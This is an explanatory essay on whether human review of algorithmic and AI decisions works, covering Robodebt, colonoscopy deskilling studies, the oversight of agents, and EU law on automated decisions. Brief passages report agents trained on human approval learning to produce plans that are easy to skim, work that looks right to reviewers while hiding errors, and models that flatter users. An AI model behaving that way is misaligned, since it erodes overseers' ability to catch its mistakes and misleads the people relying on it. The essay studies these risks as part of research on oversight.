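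IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the scheme's initial automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". But adding a person to approve each debt might have achieved little. A clerk who saw only the averaged income could not have spotted an error, just as one who sees only a risk score cannot. Even if the clerk had payslips for every fortnight, applying the method more carefully would not have made it lawful.

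Some people identified the problem while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, adds that the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Yet the government didn't announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt but left the same calculation in place for everyone else. The Commission recommended that Australia consider a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could look for errors across a whole scheme without waiting for individual appeals.

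## Whether overseers keep the skill to oversee

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens to people who check a model every working day for years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that these people get worse at checking, because the model now does the work that used to keep their skills in practice. A better model takes over more of that work, so it may leave its overseer less able to catch the errors that remain. The article's example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

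Each step of this argument holds in some jobs but not others. Anyone can check a path drawn through a maze, but noticing a missing clause takes a lot of skill. Automation also erodes some skills more than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened the abilities an overseer needs: following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. But the paper also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. Students using calculators still had to decide what to calculate, whereas they can leave that decision to a language model.

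How much practice overseers lose depends on their role in the decision. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the software's output still practises on every patient. Under deferral, the software passes her the hard cases, so she rarely practises on ordinary ones. Someone who only monitors a system gets the least practice.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before and the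 three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and they had stayed in practice. The second period included about four fifths as many unaided procedures as the first, plus 734 with the software. If AI caused the drop, a change of habit therefore seems more likely than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to seeing growths marked may search the screen less thoroughly when the marks are absent. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months. In a letter with the same title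 as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have redirected their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This would be harmless only if they could still search properly with the software off.

The fall in detection may also have had nothing to do with AI, since the study was observational. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Osmani suggested that overwork had lowered detection. But the doctors' total workload may have grown much less, because the increase came mainly from Poland suspending its bowel screening programme, which freed the centres to take other patients from the waiting list. A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

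Detection with the software on was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. A change in the mix of patients would explain why both later rates were lower, although the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centre with the highest starting rate, perhaps because its earlier results had been lucky, but that doesn't explain why detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't change. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it "hypothesis-generating".

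*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
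| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, note that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any harm may therefore be temporary.

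A Japanese study fits that explanation less well, because its doctors also worked with and without the software during the same period. Kudo, Ide and colleagues compared 4,712 matched patients over three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some harm, and the team accepts in *Reply to Henry and East* that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected its results.

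None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) did randomly choose which American veterans' facilities received the software. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted it and fell slightly elsewhere. Any deskilling was evidently too small to cancel the software's benefit, but we can't infer from this how the doctors would have done unaided.

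Unaided detection is also an imperfect measure of oversight. These detection rates show how patients would fare if the software broke down. They don't show how many growths an overseer finds that the software misses, which is what her contribution depends on while it is running.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Overseers may also never acquire the skill in the first place, a risk that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". The evidence for this risk is stronger than the evidence for skill loss, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and people who had used it did worse on three further problems and gave up more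 readily.

The design of AI assistance can affect whether people keep their skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help. They did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who had practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. According to the paper, such experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

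People may even learn to notice more by working with assistance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided procedures, those trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to search carefully. But with three doctors in each group, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

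A supervisor can't use a trainee's results with the model to judge what she has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better while using AI than they did later without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

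### When errors become rare

Even an overseer who keeps all her skill may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, because errors become rarer and people miss more of their targets when those are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

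Some of this is sensible. When cancerous cells are rare, a doubtful cell is probably harmless, so someone trying to minimize mistakes should call fewer doubtful cells cancerous. This becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 predictions and catches a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer.

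| Model's error rate | Errors | Share she catches | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| 6% | 600 | 30% | 180 | 420 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 6% lets slightly more errors through, because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. At 1%, far fewer get through, even though she catches only a fifth of them. A better model can therefore make people safer even when each remaining error is harder to catch. But if each check takes two minutes, she spends about 33 minutes per error caught with the worst model and nearly 17 hours with the best. With the best model, 20 unjustified overrides would also add as many errors as she catches.

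In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells to 50% in the practice images on which people received feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the real work. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. This gives some support to planting errors in a reviewer's work, though the participants were looking for cancerous cells rather than a model's mistakes.

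### Work that takes many steps

An AI agent may search for information, run calculations and edit files before anyone looks at the result. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, independent of the others, the chance of at least one serious error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over 100. Someone who reviews only the end result may miss the error. Anthropic's trial with analysts showed how much an agent's early choices can shape a conclusion that looks sound.

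*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to be equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in reviewers' workload.

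Agents usually produce a trace, a record of their steps and reasons, but long traces are hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These studies are small, but they suggest that helping reviewers work faster doesn't necessarily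 help them catch more errors.

People with relevant expertise can still catch errors in AI agents' work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. Errors that the person caught in the agents' work accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. Spotting them often required scientific judgment or looking at the experimental output, especially in charts that one of the agents had drawn. The percentages cover only corrected errors, so they don't show how many the whole team missed.

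### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies now build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests she stops reading them (approval fatigue). The agent also does the work that would have maintained her skills and her understanding of the situation.

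They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training on her approvals rewards the agent for producing more of them, which encourages her to skim. This can happen without any developer intending it, once approval becomes a poor measure of whether the work is right.

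Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** users go through cognitive forcing, such as recording their own view first, or say what evidence would change their minds.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** the agent works within set limits, software handles routine checks, and users review related actions together.
- **Monitoring the overseer:** employers track review times, overrides and requests for evidence, and plant errors.
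- **Training:** staff regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is flagging.
- **Scheduling:** employers enforce breaks, rotate staff and divide long tasks into shifts.
- **Roles:** overseers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the output, and face no productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Some of these methods have better support than others. Asking medical professionals to record their own view before seeing the algorithm's has done little. Faster reviews and fewer overrides may mean that a reviewer is tired or is working with a better system. Planting errors can distinguish the two by showing whether the reviewer still catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

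Practicing without AI also puts patients at some risk. If detection software helps doctors find adenomas in four more patients per 100, as the American trial suggests, doctors who practice without it would miss adenomas in about four more people per 100 colonoscopies. They could practice on simulations instead, provided the skill carries over to real patients.

The evidence that overseeing agents wears people down is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues note that this study had 54 participants and that other researchers have criticised its analysis. Writing an essay with AI also differs from checking an agent's work. A proper test would randomly assign overseers to different working arrangements, follow them for months and measure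 how many known errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on whether people's abilities decline in different workplaces. Until then, their case is strongest for approval fatigue, which an employer can reduce without knowing whether anyone has lost a skill.

### Auditing work one can't do

The World Economic Forum article proposes testing whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. That seems too strict as a general test, since a statistician who can't read a scan can still discover that a model underestimates cancer. If auditing requires different skills from doing the task, an overseer could lose the ability to do the task and still audit the model well.

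This works when something other than the overseer's judgment, such as a biopsy or a repaid loan, shows whether the answer was right. Someone still has to provide that evidence. The statistician depends on pathologists who can recognise a malignant tumour, and an audit of missed adenomas needs a doctor who can find them. An organisation may therefore not need every reviewer to keep the original skill, but it needs to know who still has it.

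Auditing is harder when no such standard exists or the result arrives too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on AI-produced safety research, warns that training on human approval makes work look right to human judges, and that its errors may not resemble those reviewers know from human work. More of this work also puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Experts could miss these errors too, so keeping their skills fresh wouldn't be enough. But when an argument looks sound and no outcome will expose its flaws, a reviewer who can't do the task is even less able to find them.

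## Should a human be required? The arguments and the law

An organisation can assign a reviewer to a model simply because it expects better decisions. A law that requires a reviewer needs a stronger justification, because it also applies where the reviewer makes decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". People defend these rules by arguing that a person will catch the model's mistakes, that someone must answer for the decision, or that everyone deserves consideration as an individual.

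### Catching mistakes

The argument from error correction has five premises, four of them mainly empirical:

1. The model will make mistakes that seriously harm people (empirical).
2. A reviewer will notice enough of these mistakes in time (empirical).
3. Her overrides will prevent more harm than they cause (empirical, once we have decided how bad each kind of mistake is).
4. No cheaper safeguard would work as well (empirical).
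5. Organisations should prevent serious harm when they can do so at a reasonable cost (moral).

Hardly anyone disputes the moral premise, and every model makes mistakes, so the argument for requiring a human depends mostly on whether reviewers notice errors and whether their overrides do more good than harm. Green's first objection is that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them. The experiments largely support him where the model outperforms people, since adding a person made average results worse. But Colorado's child protection teams probably did better with an algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone, so his objection doesn't hold everywhere. The argument can justify requiring a reviewer for a particular use that someone has tested, but not for every high-stakes use in advance.

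Reviewing an accurate model's decisions can take many hours and introduce new errors. Suppose a model decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. It refuses 10,000, 1,000 of them wrongly, and approves 90,000, also 1,000 of them wrongly. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each file, correct 30% of the errors they see and mistakenly reverse 1% of the right decisions.

| What reviewers check | Hours of work | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors that remain |
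|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Every decision | 16,667 | 600 | 980 | 2,380 |
| Refusals only | 1,667 | 300 | 90 | 1,790 |

Reviewing every decision increases errors, even though the reviewers wrongly reverse only one correct decision in 100. It also harms the claimants it should protect, because the reviewers approve 300 whom the model wrongly refused but refuse 890 whom it rightly approved. Reviewing only refusals takes a tenth of the time and reduces errors, because one refusal in ten is wrong, compared with one approval in 90. A law that requires review only of decisions against the claimant could therefore do more good than one that covers every decision.

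These numbers assume that the model stays as accurate as it was in testing. A defender of full review could reply that nobody will notice if it gets worse. That is a good reason to keep checking some of its decisions, but it doesn't require checking all of them.

### Answering for the decision

The argument from responsibility relies more on moral premises:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody owes that person an explanation and, if the decision was wrong, a remedy (moral).
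2. A model can't owe anyone anything (conceptual and moral).
3. Unless a person approves each decision, nobody will be answerable for it (empirical).
4. The person who approves it has enough control and understanding to answer for it fairly (empirical).

The third premise is not true in general. A car maker can be liable for faulty brakes even though no employee intended the accident, and a government can be liable for an unlawful scheme. The Royal Commission into Robodebt criticised ministers and senior officials, although computers had produced the debts.

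A supporter of the argument can reply that responsibility often disappears in large organisations. The supplier blames the agency for misusing the model, the agency blames the supplier for building it badly, and the victim gets nothing. Naming a person for each decision prevents this, and she may be more careful if she knows she will have to defend it. But fear of blame doesn't necessarily make people decide better. Bail judges facing a competitive election followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, yet defendants' misconduct changed little.

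The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a more serious problem with the fourth premise. She argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the system's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also discusses the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to the EDPS, ice on the plane's sensors briefly cut off its airspeed data, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots didn't recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training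 for flying manually in such conditions. "Pilot error" accurately describes the last few minutes, but it leaves out the people who decided how to train pilots and when the autopilot would hand over control.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators found that its system didn't do enough to ensure she was paying attention. The person in the crumple zone may therefore be partly to blame, but Uber had given this driver the kind of monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

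Requiring a person to approve every decision can make it harder to hold anyone to account. The agency can point out that an official approved the decision, the official can say that she followed the tool, and the supplier can say that the tool only gave advice. Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

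The moral premises still hold despite these objections, but they support a different rule. Someone who can change or withdraw the model, such as the head of the agency that chose to use it, should answer for the model as a whole. A reviewer should answer only for what she could have known and done.

### Being treated as an individual

The remaining argument concerns what people deserve, even when a prediction about them is accurate:

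1. People who face a decision that could ruin their lives deserve to have their own circumstances considered, including reasons that nobody foresaw (moral).
2. A model can respond only to the kinds of reason that its designers or its training data anticipated (empirical).
3. A human reviewer can recognise and weigh other reasons (empirical).
4. She will have the time, information and authority to do so (empirical).

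A claimant might miss an interview because her father is dying, and a model might recommend stopping her benefits because she is likely to miss the next one too. The prediction may well be right. Unlike Professor Glotz's broken leg, which changed the probability that he would go to the cinema, the father's illness matters because it would be cruel to punish her for being with him. The judges in Virginia who were lenient towards young defendants may have reasoned similarly.

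Experiments that measure accuracy therefore can't refute this argument. In setting it out, Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who have both written about whether justice requires a human decision. Huq doubts that it does, and suggests that people may be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

One reason to doubt that a human should be required is that a person who can consider unforeseen reasons can also consider bad ones. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Discretion also makes outcomes less consistent, since two claimants with dying fathers may get different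 decisions because one has a kinder clerk.

Language models make the second premise harder to defend. A fixed risk score cannot take account of the father's illness, but a language model can read the claimant's letter and recommend an exception that no designer thought of. If such models came to weigh unusual reasons as well as clerks do, the argument would need another moral premise, that a human being must consider those reasons. Someone might defend that premise by saying that only a person who could lose a parent can really understand the letter. This is a moral disagreement, so testing the models' accuracy could not settle it.

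Even this stronger version of the argument doesn't justify a token reviewer, because a clerk who approves a recommendation in 20 seconds hasn't considered the claimant as an individual. Some claimants may also prefer a quick, accurate decision to a human one. A right to ask for a person would respect both their preference and that of claimants who want a human decision, as long as claimants know about the right and someone with enough time answers the request.

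### Reassurance without protection

Requiring human oversight can also make people trust a system more than they should. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same model to plan treatment. One applies the model's plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. The article says there is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces risk. People tend to assume that a human will notice special circumstances, explain the decision, listen to objections and take responsibility.

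In the article's example, the model diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors 80%. The 100-case example used the same figures, and an overseer with some skill still lowered the score to 88. If the doctors' oversight had the same effect, patients who chose their hospital because it felt safer would be slightly more likely to get a wrong diagnosis.

The false reassurance can affect organisations too. The EDPS warns that they may neglect testing because they expect staff to catch errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. The system's makers assumed that oncologists would notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

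Patients who prefer the hospital with doctors aren't necessarily irrational, since they may value an explanation or a chance to object more than two percentage points of accuracy. In-Mind criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating on risk and overlooking these benefits. But patients receive them only if the doctor can explain the treatment plan and has the authority to change it. A hospital that advertises human review should be able to show which of these things its doctors do.

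### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known legal rule of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a loan or a benefit would usually count as such an effect.

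The GDPR makes three exceptions to its general restriction on fully automated decisions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

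The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee click "approve" and claim that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities rejected such token involvement in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

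The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another way of avoiding Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. When a woman who could not get a loan asked about her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how such scores work, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decided whom to lend to.

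The Court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee makes the formal decision.

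The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, since a company can still rely on one of the exceptions. It also leaves "strongly" undefined. The German court had found here that a low score led to a refusal almost every time, but a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the officers would have reached the same conclusion by themselves in 93% of cases, they relied on the system very little, but if they would have done so in only 60%, it determined many of their decisions. A regulator would need to know what officers decide without the score, for example from a trial that hides it in some cases.

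These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a larger package on digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system as well as the decision. It classifies as high-risk many uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and courts. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

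The system must enable its overseers, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But they don't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors or that reviewed decisions are better than the model's own.

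The AI Act names a specific psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. It describes the bias as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), and obliges providers to enable awareness of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce. It also criticises how the Act divides responsibility, because the focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias.

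A provider could put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides whether each reviewer gets three minutes per case or thirty. Awareness may not help much anyway, since training didn't stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

#### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

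A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each reviewer alone would wrongly confirm 20. If their errors were independent, both would confirm about four of the same matches. But if ten of the pairs look so alike that every reviewer confirms them, and each reviewer also confirms one in nine of the other 90 at random, each still confirms 20 alone, but both confirm about 11 of the same matches. The second reviewer removes most of the careless errors but none of those caused by a close resemblance. Reviewers could catch those only by checking something besides the faces, such as where the suspect was at the time.

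### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to its *Timeline*. The main reasons for the delay, according to the regulation, were that technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

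| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell it to private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

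The new regulation leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it may affect where the article applies. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety laws already provide equivalent or better protection, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14. The regulation also relaxes a general duty on staff training. Organisations must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to choose competent overseers remains.

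Until these dates, Europe relies mainly on the GDPR, which already applies to automated decisions about people but includes much less on how to design a system so that someone can oversee it.

### What regulators count as real review

The EDPS paper says that it doesn't interpret the law, but it describes what a data protection authority considers genuine oversight. It defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", rather than a formality. Effective oversight has a tangible positive effect, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

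This test is more demanding than the one in the 2018 guidelines. If a doctor has the authority to change a diagnosis, knows her field and reads the whole file, the decision is not "solely" automated. But if her overrides lower accuracy from 90% to 88% and have no other benefit, her involvement doesn't meet the EDPS's definitions. An organisation could therefore comply with Article 22 without having effective oversight.

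Formal authority to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice, as Poland's employment service shows. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

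The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated, and arrange oversight accordingly, when staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations. This is similar to the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much staff depend on the tool, how much time they have, what training they receive, and whether managers welcome disagreement.

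Some of its other advice has weaker support. It suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the model's, but this has done little for medical professionals in experiments. It also recommends giving reviewers explanations, though it acknowledges that these can increase over-reliance. An agency that followed all this advice would still have to measure whether its reviewers improved decisions.

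The EDPS also points out that some harm occurs before any review. If the police arrest someone because software wrongly identified him as a suspect, releasing him an hour later corrects the error, but he has still spent an hour under arrest. The EDPS concludes that authorities should ban systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on reviewers to repair the damage.

### Making the agency justify the tool

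Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only if the public then reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process.

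Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof by making the agency show that a reviewer helps. Under most oversight rules, reviewers are presumed to help unless someone shows otherwise. The proposal also allows people to object to problems that no reviewer could fix. Lawyers examining Robodebt before its launch, for example, could have asked whether the government had the power to average people's incomes.

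The proposal has its own difficulties. An agency can't easily show that oversight works before anyone has used the tool. It could first run a limited randomised trial, as the researchers did in Colorado and Dane County, but then some people's cases would depend on an unproven system. Requiring public approval also may not protect defendants and benefit claimants, who are often unpopular minorities. And because the old procedure continues during the review, delay harms people too if officials are less accurate or more biased without the tool. The agency should therefore have to report how well the existing procedure works, so that the public can compare the two.

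Approval before use can't reveal what goes wrong later, so agencies would also need to monitor results. Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example investigates a random sample of 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions. At a 2% error rate, it should find about 20 errors. If the rate doubled, the agency would find about 40, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Even if each investigation took an hour and included a call to the claimant, the audit would take 1,000 hours, compared with almost 17,000 for a ten-minute check of every decision.

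A random sample may still miss harm to a small group. If one claimant in 100 has a rare type of income, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such people. If the model gets a fifth of their claims wrong, the sample will include only about two of those errors, which an auditor could easily overlook. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where risk is high or the model's confidence is low. It also notes that the main weakness of sampling is that errors have usually taken effect by the time anyone finds them. People outside the sample get no help from it and still need a way to appeal.

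Auditors can also become too close to the people they audit. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", in which institutions would have built-in safeguards against biased or careless overseers. Auditors would serve limited terms, several people would share decisions, agencies would publish tests of how well their oversight works, and people could challenge the results in court. Laux acknowledges that this wouldn't make AI free of risk. The EDPS adds that it might fail in an organisation whose own norms are biased, since several people who share a prejudice can agree on an unfair decision.

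### Oversight as relations among people

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, criticises the usual focus on one person and one machine. She argues that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields including radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with other people.

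On this view, a model can weaken oversight without misleading anyone about a particular case. A doctor who gets a confident answer from software may stop asking her colleagues, and over time fewer people tell her when she is wrong. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. She concludes that professionals need to maintain their relationships with each other, especially those that involve disagreement.

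Reviewers' relationships with developers matter because a reviewer may correct the same error every day without ever reaching the person who could fix it. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work together, and professionals to help collect data and design and monitor models. Call workers in Allegheny County could override a score distorted by a technical fault, but only someone with access to the software could fix the fault.

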